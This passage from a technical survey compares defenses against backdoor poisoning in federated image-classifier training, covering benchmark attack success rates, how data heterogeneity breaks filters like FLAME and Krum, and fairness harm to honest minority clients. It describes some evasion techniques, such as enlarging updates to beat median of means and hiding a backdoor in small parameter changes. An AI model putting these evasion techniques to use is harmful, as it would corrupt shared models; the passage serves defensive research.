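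The experiment locates the boundary for particular defenses on particular tasks, but it can't show that every defense must have one. FoolsGold succeeded in the one-class test, which is a counterexample to the simplest version of that claim. A more defensible version is that each defense that relies on updates alone fails under some combination of honest data and attack. This follows from the earlier argument that a server can receive identical updates from an honest client and a malicious one.

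That argument doesn't require clients to differ much overall. It applies even if just one hospital sees a rare lesion that no other hospital sees and the remaining clients have IID data. The α of a Dirichlet split doesn't measure this because it describes how unevenly labels are distributed across clients, not whether other clients can check them.

FLAME's results also suggest that no single measure of how much clients' data differ predicts failure. When each client has two equally common classes, two of its examples picked at random share a label 50% of the time. At Dir(0.3) the average is about 33%, yet FLAME failed at Dir(0.3) and not with two classes. In these tests the Dirichlet split also gave clients unequal amounts of data, which may have made the task harder. But FLAME still worked with unequal amounts on CIFAR-10 when the label shares were the same, so quantity alone cannot explain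 the difference.

An operator can still test a chosen rule at several values of α to see how much margin it has on a given task, provided they also vary the attack. Ye and colleagues recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield only where clients' data differ mildly, and suggest personalised models where the data differ more.

The boundary applies to defenses that try to tell clients apart. Norm clipping and other limiting rules do not, so they need a separate test.

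### Filtering and limiting rules without a central server

Bouchiha, Blanc and Han provide such a test in *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server. Each client trains its own model, exchanges models with its neighbours in a network, and applies an aggregation rule to the models it receives. It then averages the result with its own model, giving the two equal weight. The main tests have 20 clients with ten neighbours each, and three clients (15%) are malicious.

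The table compares IID data with Dir(0.5) under A3FL, an optimised-trigger attack. The traffic-sign dataset, GTSRB, has 43 classes. Each ASR is the highest at any honest client, not the average.

| Rule | Traffic signs, IID | Traffic signs, Dir(0.5) | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, Dir(0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Krum | 4.9% | 85.1% | 37.0% | 77.6% |
| FLAME | 4.7% | 36.4% | 40.0% | 43.6% |
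| Trimmed mean | 42.0% | 39.0% | 25.6% | 41.7% |
| Norm clipping | 58.2% | 52.7% | 23.5% | 38.8% |

On traffic signs, the filtering rules were excellent with IID data and much worse with non-IID data, while the limiting rules hardly changed. When honest clients' updates are no closer to one another than to the attackers' updates, Multi-Krum accepts the attackers' updates and discards honest ones that would have counteracted them. At Dir(0.5), Multi-Krum was considerably worse than plain averaging with no defense, which had an ASR of 58.4%.

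Norm clipping doesn't rely on honest clients agreeing, and it was stable here, but it gave little protection. At 52.7%, it was only slightly better than plain averaging, probably because A3FL's updates were of ordinary length. The trimmed mean did somewhat better, at 39.0%.

The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-10, where both limiting rules also got worse. Limiting rules are therefore less sensitive to the split in some settings, but non-IID data can still make them less effective. Averaged over all 13 defenses and both datasets, the ASR under A3FL rose from 33% with IID data to 52% with non-IID data.

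Filtering can also work when clients' data differ if it uses another basis for comparison. In ABALANCE, each client compares incoming models with its own and adjusts the acceptance threshold as training proceeds. On traffic signs, this held A3FL's ASR to 4.8% with IID data and 7.4% at Dir(0.5). These results come from Bouchiha and colleagues, who designed the rule. Against IBA, another optimised-trigger attack, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was about 91%, little better than would be expected from plain averaging. A central server could compare models in the same way as these clients only if it had data of its own to train a model on, such as FLTrust's root dataset.

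Several features of the benchmark may exaggerate the failures that a central server would see:

- Attackers are unevenly spread between neighbourhoods. If neighbours are chosen at random, an honest client has about a 12% chance of having all three attackers among its ten neighbours. About two of the 17 honest clients would then face a malicious share of 30% instead of 15%, and the benchmark reports the worst client.
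- A backdoor can keep circulating. An honest client that accepts a malicious model passes on part of the backdoor, and later malicious models then look more normal to its neighbours.
- The shape of the network matters. In a test on movement data from phones, the peak ASR without a defense ranged from 65% to 98% depending on how the clients were connected.

Bouchiha and colleagues ran some tests with a central server, using the movement data and the Neurotoxin attack. Multi-Krum and FLAME held the ASR to roughly 16% to 21% in these tests, and generally did worse without a server. The tests with a server did not compare IID with non-IID data, so they can't show whether the jump in Multi-Krum's ASR would also occur with a central server.

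### The same comparison with a central server

The *FedBAP* experiments help to fill this gap. The benchmark comparison earlier used only their non-IID results, but Yan and colleagues also ran the same attacks on IID data, with a central server and ten clients per round. These are the average ASRs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Rule | Fixed trigger, IID | Fixed trigger, non-IID | A3FL, IID | A3FL, non-IID |
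| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 99.1% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 4.9% | 1.3% | 5.7% | 10.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 3.5% | 56.1% | 4.9% | 99.7% |
| FLAME | 3.5% | 93.4% | 3.9% | 100.0% |
| FLTrust | 64.7% | 88.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RLR | 71.6% | 70.3% | 100.0% | 97.6% |

Multi-Krum and FLAME again went from near-complete protection to little or none, so filtering can also fail in learning with a server. Krum kept the ASR low on both splits, but under the fixed-trigger attack its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 44.0%.

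RLR's results hardly changed because it was already failing with IID data. *FLAIN* (2024), which proposes another defense, describes RLR as weaker on non-IID data and sensitive to the share of malicious clients. The IID results here suggest that non-IID data are not RLR's only problem.

The attacker sometimes did worse when clients' data differed more. The layer attack reached 97.1% against Multi-Krum with IID data but 20.5% with non-IID data. Against FLTrust, it fell from 94.4% to 29.3%. This may be because the attacker simulates honest clients less accurately when their data differ.

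FLAME also remained effective on CIFAR-100 when the split changed to non-IID, with an ASR of 0.6% for the fixed trigger and 1.3% for A3FL. As noted earlier, the description of the non-IID split is ambiguous, so these results show the direction in which ASR changes more reliably than how different the clients' data must be to change it.

### Why the studies disagree about FLAME

FLAME was among the best defenses in Ye and colleagues' tests and in *BackDFL*, but did worse than plain averaging in *BackFed*. Part of the disagreement arises because the tests compared FLAME with different defenses. Ye and colleagues compared it only with other defenses that identify malicious clients, not with Krum or norm clipping. In *BackDFL*, FLAME's average ASR over two datasets and three attacks, calculated from the results table, was about 36%, which was the second lowest of 13 defenses but still not good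 protection. Under A3FL on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, FLAME ranked only seventh.

The remaining disagreement is still large. The table lists results for CIFAR-10 with non-IID data.

| Study | Updates compared | Malicious share | Split | Attack | FLAME's ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ye and colleagues | 25 | 30% | Dir(0.5) | Distributed trigger | Below 20% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 10 | 20% | Dir(0.3) | Distributed trigger | 10.3% |
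| Dao and colleagues | 10 | 10% | Dir(0.5) | Distributed trigger | 49.6% |
| Dao and colleagues | 10 | 10% | Dir(0.5) | Fixed trigger | 84.2% |
| Yan and colleagues | 10 | 10% | Group split, unclear degree | Fixed trigger | 93.4% |
| Bouchiha and colleagues | About 10 | 15% | Dir(0.5) | A3FL | 43.6% |

Having few clients per round may help explain FLAME's failures, since density is hard to judge from ten clients' updates. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with rounds of 60 to 90 clients drawn from 100, a quarter of them malicious, and it removed the backdoor every time. But small rounds cannot fully explain the failures, because FLAME also worked with ten clients per round in Lyu and colleagues' tests and in Yan and colleagues' IID tests.

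FLAME's required cluster size doesn't favour larger rounds either. With ten clients, one of them malicious, the cluster must contain six clients, so three of the nine honest clients can be outliers. With 25 clients, 30% of them malicious, it must contain 13 of the 17 or 18 honest clients, so a smaller fraction can be outliers. Small rounds and uneven data might still do more harm together than either does alone, but none of these studies varied both.

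A larger share of malicious clients probably doesn't explain FLAME's better results, though nobody has tested this in the *BackFed* setting. FLAME did better in the studies with 15% to 30% malicious clients than in those with 10%, but when Yan and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 40% and kept everything else the same, most defenses got worse.

The type of attack explains some of the gap, since FLAME did much better against the distributed trigger in *BackFed* than against the fixed one. But the distributed trigger's ASR was still 49.6% under FLAME, compared with 37.8% under plain averaging, while Ye and colleagues reported that FLAME worked against a distributed trigger at the same α. How long malicious clients train could explain more of the gap, since FLAME failed on one of Ye and colleagues' splits when these clients made one pass over their data instead of three. Rerunning the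 *BackFed* attack with different numbers of passes would test this.

The timing of the attack could also matter. Dao and colleagues attack a model that has already converged, when honest updates no longer share a strong common direction and may form a looser group. In *BackDFL*, the attack starts at round 30 of a 100-round run. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no study here ran the same attack both early and late in training.

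Implementation is the hardest factor to rule out. FLAME's results can depend on whether a program compares whole models or only updates, how much noise it adds, and what it does when no cluster forms. Ye and colleagues report high recall at Dir(0.5), while Dao and colleagues report a recall of 11.5%, so their results differ in the clustering itself, not just in the effect of the noise added afterward. None of these studies compared two versions of FLAME on the same updates.

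Results can vary widely even within one benchmark. For traffic signs under the A3FL attack, Bouchiha and colleagues report an ASR of 36.4% for FLAME at Dir(0.5) in their main table, but only 3% to 6% in a separate test covering Dir(0.3) to Dir(1.0), which may be because the attack was shorter in that test. Increasing the training batch size from 16 to 64 also lowered FLAME's ASR from 51.3% to 10.4%.

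The best-supported explanation is that FLAME is very sensitive to the split, and that Dir(0.5) is close to the point where it fails. Yan and colleagues show the effect of the split while holding the attacks and round size fixed, and Ye and colleagues place FLAME's limit on CIFAR-10 at about Dir(0.4). Near that limit, a modest change in the attack, the training settings or the code could turn a success into a failure. Checking this would require running each version of FLAME on the same splits, with 10 and 25 clients per round and with 10% and 30% of them malicious.

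## What filtering costs honest clients with unusual data

The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how filtering affects the honest clients it rejects. If the server keeps rejecting a minority client, the model learns nothing from that client's data and may work badly for the people those data describe. *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning* warns that defenses may discriminate in this way against minority groups whose data differ for legitimate reasons.

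*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) calls the mistaken flagging of honest clients a common risk when clients' data differ, citing Touat and Bouchenak (2023) among others. It adds that a hospital wrongly flagged as malicious may lose its reputation, its place in later projects and any payment for taking part, and may stop cooperating altogether.

### The clients that Krum never selected

Wang and colleagues counted how often Krum and Multi-Krum accepted each client. They divided CIFAR-10 among 200 clients with a Dirichlet(0.5) split, and the server picked ten per round. CIFAR-10 has no photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, so they collected some and divided them between ten honest clients and an attacker, which labelled its share "truck". The attacker took part in every tenth round.

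Krum stopped the attack by excluding everyone who held the unusual photographs. It never selected the attacker or any of the ten honest clients among them, although random selection would have picked one of those honest clients about once every 20 rounds.

Multi-Krum occasionally accepted the honest clients with Southwest planes, but only when the server happened to pick several of them for the same round. With ten such clients among 200, each would share its round with another about 35% of the time.

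Rules that reject no clients can do similar harm. Wang and colleagues instead added noise to the combined model, which weakened the backdoor but also reduced accuracy. At higher noise levels, accuracy fell more on Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10's own airplanes.

### Measuring the harm to each client

A model has accuracy parity if it is equally accurate on every client's data. To measure how close a model comes to this, Wang and colleagues divide the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest:

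$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

The ratio is 1 when all clients have the same accuracy and 0 when the model gets everything wrong for one of them.

One experiment tested Krum's effect on the AP ratio using IID data, so that ordinary differences between clients would not affect the ratio. Each of 90 clients held a share of CIFAR-10 and participated in every round. One honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes, which CIFAR-10 lacks. An attacker with mislabelled photographs of Southwest planes participated for 50 rounds. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected the client with the WOW planes. The model then classified those planes poorly, which lowered the AP ratio. Plain averaging gave a higher ratio but let the backdoor in.

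Krum uses only one update per round, so it also discarded nearly all the other honest clients' updates. This did those clients little harm because the selected update came from a client with the same kind of data. Rejecting a client's update does the most harm when no accepted client has similar data.

Average accuracy can hide this harm, as a rough calculation shows. Each client has about 556 CIFAR-10 images, so the WOW planes make up 51% of the unusual client's data. Suppose the model classifies 85% of ordinary images correctly but only 20% of the WOW planes. Accuracy is then about 52% for the unusual client and 85% for everyone else, which gives an AP ratio of 0.61. The average over 90 clients falls only from 85% to 84.6%.

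The AP ratio depends on just two clients, so it would also be 0.61 if half of the clients had an accuracy of 52%. A model equally useless for everyone scores 1. A client with few test examples can also have a very high or low accuracy by chance. Testers can learn more by training one model with plain averaging and another with the defense, both without attackers, and calculating how much accuracy each client loses with the defense. They can then report the largest loss and the number of clients that lose more than, say, five points.

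Even separate results for every client can hide harm to a group of people spread across many clients. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) points out that one client may hold data from several groups defined by attributes such as race or gender. Suppose 2% of the patients at each of ten hospitals have a skin tone for which the model works badly. No hospital looks unusual, and even if the model fails for all these patients, each hospital's accuracy drops by at most two points. The tester needs results by group to see the problem, but the server often has no information about which groups the data come from.

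*Fairis* (2026) describes fairness poisoning attacks, which make a model's results less fair while keeping its accuracy close to normal. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean filter out unusual updates but don't measure fairness, so they can let such an attack through while rejecting honest minority clients.

### How RLR affects the weakest class

In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021) measured harm by class instead of by client. Their measure, which they call bias, is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst classes. Ten clients trained the model, and one of them was an attacker that put a trigger on all its images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results without a defense and with RLR, averaged over five runs.

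| Split | ASR, without → with RLR | Accuracy, without → with RLR | Gap between best and worst class, without → with RLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dir(1.0) | 89.7% → 20.2% | 75.7% → 74.1% | 35.2 → 45.5 points |
| Dir(0.5) | 90.4% → 13.3% | 74.6% → 69.4% | 32.0 → 63.1 points |
| Dir(0.25) | 91.5% → 29.9% | 71.8% → 57.1% | 56.5 → 90.3 points |

At α = 0.25, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst classes averaged 90.3 points. Accuracy on the best class can't exceed 100%, so accuracy on the worst class averaged less than 10%. At α = 0.5, overall accuracy fell by only five points, but the gap nearly doubled.

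RLR reverses a parameter's change when too few clients agree on its direction. With ten clients and a small α, only one or two may have many examples of a given class, which is too few to reach the agreement threshold. The server can then move the model in the opposite direction from those clients' updates, which is worse for them than being ignored.

The harm was smaller on clothing photographs. At α = 0.25, RLR cut the attack success rate from 77.3% to 0.4%, but accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.1% and the gap grew from 33.9 to 51.6 points.

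On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.25, the standard deviation between runs was about 21 points for both the gap without RLR and the ASR with it. But the gap with RLR varied by only 1.4 points, so the damage to the worst class was consistent. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu don't report their vote threshold, and a lower one might have done less harm.

Uneven data also widen the gap without any attack or defense. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, it grew from 29 points at α = 1.0 to 43 at α = 0.25. A large gap under a defense is therefore evidence of harm only if it exceeds the gap under plain averaging on the same split.

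RLR is not the only method with this problem. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025) reports that three robust training methods can themselves introduce unfairness.

### Rejections when nobody attacks

Dao and colleagues measured the cost of defenses in runs without attackers:

| Defense | False positive rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | rejects nobody | 74.8% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 0.0% | 72.5% |
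| FLDetector | 5% | 74.1% |
| RFLBAT, another detector | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| DeepSight | 25.6% | 73.7% |
| FLAME | 39.3% | 72.6% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.1% | 61.3% |

These results almost certainly come from CIFAR-10, although they appear in an appendix section on FEMNIST and their captions don't name a dataset. Plain averaging's 74.8% is close to the 74.0% that Dao and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 model before any attack. FoolsGold's accuracy in the same results is 10.2%, about what guessing would give among CIFAR-10's ten classes, whereas guessing among FEMNIST's 62 would give less than 2%.

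Multi-Krum's false positive rate is zero only because, as noted earlier, the server was correctly configured for zero attackers. A server that rejects nobody is averaging, so Multi-Krum's accuracy should have matched plain averaging's 74.8%, but it was 2.3 points lower. Chance or some difference in settings presumably explains the gap, so differences of two or three points in this table are weak evidence about a defense.

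By that standard, FLAME's accuracy was normal even though it rejected nearly four in ten honest updates. The remaining clients may have had data similar to that of the rejected ones, so that no one lost much accuracy, or the model may have become worse for a few clients without much effect on the average. Dao and colleagues give no results per client or per class, so we can't tell which happened.

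BackdoorIndicator plants an artificial task in the shared model and uses it to look for backdoors in the clients' updates. With ten clients per round and a false positive rate of 99.1%, it would accept an honest update only about once every 11 rounds. Its accuracy was still higher than the median's 54.1%.

The median never rejects a whole client, yet it lost more than 20 points of accuracy. When most clients have few examples of a class, the median can discard the values the model needs to learn to recognise that class. The other limiting rules reached accuracies of 73.3% (norm clipping), 70.8% (trimmed mean) and 68.9% (geometric median). An operator who wants to protect minority clients therefore can't assume that a limiting rule is safer than a filter.

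### When rejecting honest clients helps the attacker

A filter that rejects many honest clients can also make an attack stronger. FLAME did so against the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, where it rejected about four honest clients per round. That estimate follows from the precision of 4.1% and recall of 11.5% that Dao and colleagues report:

1. The average over all rounds is one attacker, but a third of rounds have none. The rest therefore have about 1.5 attackers and 8.5 honest clients each.
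2. FLAME rejected 11.5% of the attackers, or about 0.17 per round.
3. Those attackers made up 4.1% of all the clients it rejected, so it rejected 0.17 / 0.041, or about 4.2 clients per round.
4. About 4.0 of the 4.2 were honest. That is 47% of the honest clients.

Rejecting 4.2 of the ten clients at random would have caught 42% of the attackers, almost four times as many as FLAME caught. About 1.3 of the 5.8 updates FLAME kept were malicious, which is the 23% given earlier.

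Let $p$ be the malicious share before filtering, $r$ the share of malicious updates that the server rejects, and $h$ the share of honest updates that it rejects. The malicious share after filtering is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-h)}$$

This is larger than $p$ whenever $h$ is larger than $r$. A filter that rejects a larger share of honest clients than of attackers therefore gives the attackers more influence than plain averaging would.

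The next table shows the same calculation for the other detectors in that test. The first three columns of figures are rounded estimates, and the ASR is measured.

| Defense | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected | Malicious share of the rest | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 3% | 83% | 3% | 12.2% |
| RFLBAT | 18% | 36% | 12% | 39.0% |
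| FLDetector | 5% | 20% | 13% | 51.9% |
| Plain averaging | 0% | 0% | 15% | 58.2% |
| DeepSight | 25% | 10% | 17% | 68.2% |
| FLAME | 47% | 12% | 23% | 84.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 98% | 67% | about 70% | 81.6% |

The attack success rate rises almost in step with the malicious share of the updates left after filtering. The three defenses that rejected a larger share of honest clients than of attackers all did worse than plain averaging. This pattern does not hold for optimised triggers, as Multi-Krum's failure against IBA showed.

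The estimates also help identify which dataset the attack-free results came from. The estimates of 25% for DeepSight and 5% for FLDetector are almost the same as their false positive rates in those results. The same calculation with their FEMNIST results gives about 8% and 21%, which don't match.

Filtering can also remove the honest clients whose data would weaken a backdoor. Krum rejected honest clients with correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, which weaken a backdoor that uses those planes. If the attacker then gets past Krum, no client is left to correct the false label. Wang and colleagues found that Krum strengthened attacks in which the attacker kept its updates close to the shared model, because Krum could select a malicious update and discard all the honest ones.

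### Why repeated exclusion is worse than random exclusion

Suppose a server rejects 40% of honest updates. If it rejects updates at random, every client still contributes in 60% of the rounds it joins, but if it always rejects the same clients, those clients never contribute.

The difference affects what the model learns. Let $L_i(w)$ be client $i$'s loss and $a_i$ the share of its updates that the server accepts. Training then roughly minimises

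$$\frac{\sum_i a_i L_i(w)}{\sum_i a_i}$$

When every $a_i$ is 0.6, this is the same average loss as without the filter. Training becomes noisier but still moves toward the same model. If the cancer centre's $a_i$ is 0, its loss drops out of the sum, and further training will not make the model fit the centre's data.

In the earlier one-parameter example, nine clients' losses were lowest at 0 and the tenth client's was lowest at 1, so the best shared value was 0.1. If the server rejects clients at random, the model stays near 0.1 on average, but if it always rejects the tenth client, the model ends at 0.

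Exclusion can also reinforce itself. As the model improves on the accepted clients' data, their updates tend to become shorter. A rejected client's loss stays high, so its update stays long and looks even more unusual in the next round.

This is a particular problem in systems that give more weight to clients for whom the model works badly. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power $q$. With $q = 1$, a client with a loss of 2.0 gives its update four times the weight that a client with a loss of 0.5 does. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the server then can't use the size of an update to tell an honest client with a high loss from an attacker who enlarges its update. Norm clipping would cancel much of the extra weight that these systems are meant to give.

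FLDetector may have repeatedly excluded the same honest clients. In *BackFed*'s CIFAR-10 tests, its precision was exactly 40.0% and its recall exactly 20.0% under all five attacks. Those figures would fit if it removed the same two of the ten attackers and the same three honest clients each time. This is only a guess, because Dao and colleagues don't say which clients it removed.

Counting rejections per client, as recommended earlier for tuning, would also show whether the same clients are repeatedly excluded. At FLAME's false positive rate of 39.3%, a client would lose about 12 of 30 updates if rejections were random, so several clients losing 20 or more would mean that the rule was systematically rejecting their updates.

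### When strict filtering is worth the cost

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) recommends strict defenses, such as Bulyan and CRFL, where ordinary accuracy is already good enough or matters less. Bulyan selects updates with a rule such as Krum and then requires a majority of them to agree on each parameter. CRFL limits the size of the model's parameters and adds random noise.

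Such protection is expensive. These are the accuracies they measured without an attack, on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs:

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 71.7% | 37.8% |
| RLR | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| DeepSight | 64.3% | 31.1% |
| Bulyan | 61.0% | 28.9% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, Bulyan lost almost a quarter of plain averaging's accuracy. The clients' data differed only mildly (Dirichlet parameter 1.0), so the loss could be larger on a more uneven split. Dao and colleagues report in their revised 2026 version that the accuracy lost by some defenses limits their use.

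The same defense can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. RLR lost 6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 here but 47 in *BackFed*. An operator therefore has to measure the loss in a simulation of their own system.

The strongest reason to accept such a loss of accuracy is that an operator can measure it before using the model, but can't measure how well a backdoor works without knowing its trigger. Suppose a group of banks trains a fraud detector together. If the filter makes the detector less accurate, the banks will see this in their tests and can plan for it, for example by checking more payments by hand. But if a backdoor lets through payments that contain the trigger, the attacker can keep using it until somebody notices.

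Filtering harms honest clients with unusual data even when nobody attacks. But leaving the filter out doesn't always protect minorities. Wang and colleagues note that backdoors triggered by rare inputs can cause failures that mostly affect small groups, such as people from one ethnic group or people with unusual handwriting.

One way to compare the two losses is to estimate the expected cost of each. Let $P$ be the probability that someone attacks the system, $T$ the number of triggered inputs the attacker would then use, and $C$ the cost of one backdoor error, counting an ordinary error as 1. Let $N$ be the number of ordinary inputs over the same period. Filtering is worthwhile if

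$$P \cdot T \cdot C \cdot (\text{ASR}_{\text{plain}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{filter}}) > N \cdot (\text{accuracy}_{\text{plain}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{filter}})$$

The same comparison works for limiting rules. Suppose an operator expects 10,000 ordinary inputs, a 10% chance of an attack, and 100 triggered inputs if it happens. With Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu's CIFAR-10 figures for RLR, the comparison comes out as follows:

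| Split | Extra ordinary errors | Backdoor errors prevented, on average | Smallest $C$ that justifies RLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dir(1.0) | 163 | 6.9 | 23 |
| Dir(0.5) | 526 | 7.7 | 68 |
| Dir(0.25) | 1,468 | 6.2 | 238 |

To justify RLR, a backdoor error has to be ten times as harmful on the most uneven split as on the mildest one. The accuracies behind this comparison come from runs with an attacker. Since an attack is unlikely in this example, an operator should also use accuracy from attack-free runs.

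If nobody can estimate $P$, the chance of an attack, the operator can instead calculate how high it must be for RLR to be worthwhile. With $C = 1{,}000$ and the most uneven split, it must be above about 2.4%.

The right side of the comparison treats all ordinary errors as equally bad, so it gives too little weight to minority clients. Suppose filtering causes a model to miss 50 more melanomas among 10,000 photographs. Overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point. But if a missed melanoma is 100 times as bad as mistaking one rash for another, those 50 misses do as much harm as 5,000 such mistakes. The operator should calculate the added errors separately for each class or group, multiply them by the harm each one does, and add up the results.

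Even a weighted total can justify making the model useless for one client if the others gain enough. An operator who finds that unacceptable can set a maximum loss for any client or group, rule out every defense that exceeds it, and compare only the remaining defenses by expected harm. The members of a hospital consortium can agree on that maximum before training starts, but the operator of a phone app usually has to choose it for the users.

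## Defenses designed for clients whose data differ

When labels are very uneven across clients, Krum, FLAME and the other common rules often exceed an operator's limit on how much accuracy any client may lose, so researchers have designed defenses for this case. Some change the updates or the way the server compares them, and others stop using a single model for all clients. An honest client and an attacker can still send identical updates, so each defense relies on an extra assumption or on evidence from outside the updates.

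### Averaging small groups first

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which makes updates more alike before the server applies an aggregation rule. The server shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies Krum, the median or another rule to the averages. This cuts the variance between the rule's inputs by about a factor of $s$.

Bucketing corrects the median's error in the earlier example, where 11 clients send −1 and 10 send +1. The median of those updates is −1, although their average is about −0.05. Suppose the server pairs clients at random, leaving one on its own, and averages the updates in each pair. About half of the pairs contain one client of each kind and average 0, and the rest split almost evenly between −1 and +1. The median of the group averages is then 0 for more than 99.9% of the possible pairings.

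Grouping has the same drawback here as in secure aggregation: one attacker contaminates a whole group, so the malicious share of the inputs can rise from $f/n$ to $sf/n$. Krum can normally be configured for up to three attackers among ten clients, but for only one when those clients are grouped into five pairs.

Bucketing also doesn't make a minority client look more ordinary than an attacker. In the seven-client example, H5 has unusual data and is 1.28 from H1. Pairing H5 with H1 halves that distance to 0.64, but pairing the attacker X1 with H1 also halves X1's distance, from 0.54 to 0.27. Instead of grouping updates at random, *Fixing by Mixing* replaces each update with the average of $n-f$ updates, made up of the original and its closest neighbours. In the same example, with $f = 2$, X1 enters all seven of these averages, while H5 enters only its own.

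Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee concerns the honest clients' overall loss, so it offers little assurance against backdoors. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related rule, median of means, which averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages for each parameter. Their attackers knew the rule, its settings and every honest update in the round. With 20 clients and IID data from CIFAR-10, one attacker failed, but two reached an ASR of 99.8%. The two attackers enlarged their updates until each dominated its group's average. This moved each parameter's median only slightly, but the shifts added up over the whole model. Repeating the grouping ten times and averaging the results made no real difference.

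Bucketing with Krum might do better, since Krum discards a distant group entirely. On present evidence, though, it is better described as a way to restore accuracy than as a backdoor defense.

### Comparing clients that hold similar data

*BoBa* starts by estimating which labels each client holds. When a model trains on an example, the gradient for the score of class $c$ is $p_c - 1$ if $c$ is the correct label and $p_c$ otherwise, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of that class. Only the correct class has a negative gradient, so training raises its score and lowers the others. The server can detect this in the last layer by adding up the changes to all the weights that feed class $c$. For a single training step, the total is proportional to

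$$u_c = \sum_j (y_{jc} - p_{jc})\, o_j$$

Here $y_{jc}$ is 1 if example $j$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $o_j$ is the total signal entering the last layer. This signal is never negative in the networks the method covers. A large $u_c$ means the client has many examples of class $c$.

The server then forms one comparison group per class from clients that hold many examples of that class. It keeps the groups similar in size and places each client in about the same number of them. Within a group, each client gets a vote from every other client whose nearest neighbours include it. A client's total number of votes determines its weight in the average.

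The main test of BoBa had 50 clients, 5 of them malicious, with 10 picked per round. An ordinary backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0% under plain averaging, 30.9% under FLTrust and 0.3% under BoBa. Main-task accuracy was 71.6% with BoBa and 68.3% with plain averaging. But clients' data differed only fairly mildly in this test, because 60% of the data were spread evenly over all clients. In further tests, the ASR stayed low even on fully sorted data, as long as fewer than about 30% of clients were malicious.

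A client with $K$ votes gets a weight proportional to $e^K$, so one vote fewer cuts its weight by 63% and five fewer cut it by more than 99%. An honest client with few near neighbours to vote for it, such as a lone cancer centre, therefore loses nearly all its influence, although the server never formally rejects it.

Attackers could also try to manipulate the groups. In one test, they made the server believe that they held every class, but this gained them nothing because the number of groups per client is capped. Sending identical copies of an update didn't help much either, with an attack success rate of 0.4% on CIFAR-10. The defense also raises a privacy concern because the server learns roughly which labels each client holds, and a hospital's labels may be diagnoses.

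### Checking directions and signs

AlignIns (Xu, Zhang and Hu, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, 2025) checks each client's update in two ways. It measures the angle between the update and the shared model's parameters, and it counts how many of the update's largest changes have the same sign as most clients' changes to the same parameters. The server rejects updates that are far from the median on either check and clips the rest.

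An attacker can keep the overall direction of an update normal while changing a small set of parameters. But the signs of a client's parameter changes also depend on its labels. If only one client has many melanomas, its largest changes may well have the opposite sign from the other clients'.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* shows how far each check gets on its own. It proposes FedDAB, which compares the clients' directions with one another, checks signs over several rounds, and also changes how clients train. An extra term in each client's loss keeps the activity inside its network close to that of the shared model. These are the ranges of ASR over four attacks on CIFAR-100, with 30% of clients malicious:

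| Checks | Dir(1.0) | Dir(0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction only | 2.2–2.7% | 21.0–33.4% |
| Signs only, largest 30% of changes | 1.0–1.7% | 12.0–12.9% |
| Direction and signs, all parameters | 1.6–2.0% | 5.4–8.5% |
| Direction and signs, with changed training | 0.8–1.0% | 1.9–2.4% |

Either check is enough on the milder split, but neither is enough on the more uneven one. FedDAB also kept the attack success rate between 2.2% and 5.8% on CIFAR-10 at Dir(0.1), with 20% to 40% of clients malicious. FLAME failed at the same α in Ye and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different attacks and a different number of clients.

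FedDAB's default cut-off is a concern for anyone with minority clients, because it rejects a client that lies more than one standard deviation from the median on either of its two checks. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, 32% of honest clients would fail each check, and up to about 53% would fail at least one if the checks were independent. Real scores won't be exactly normal, so an operator should count the rejections in a run without attackers. FedDAB's sign check also uses each client's last three rounds, which suits a consortium better than a phone app whose users rarely return.

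The same experiments also tested AlignIns, but only on Dir(1.0). Its average ASR was 4.8% on clothing photographs, 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and 9.7% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 average comes almost entirely from one test, in which half the clients were malicious and a fixed trigger reached 100%. The other eleven tests stayed at or below 3%. AlignIns trusts the majority, so it can't be expected to work when honest clients are not a majority. The results are more convincing because they come from a rival team, but the split was mild.

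Fenaux and colleagues designed, but didn't run, an attack that might get past AlignIns. The attacker trains the largest parameter changes on honest data, so that their signs look normal, and hides the backdoor in the smaller ones.

### Looking inside the clients' models

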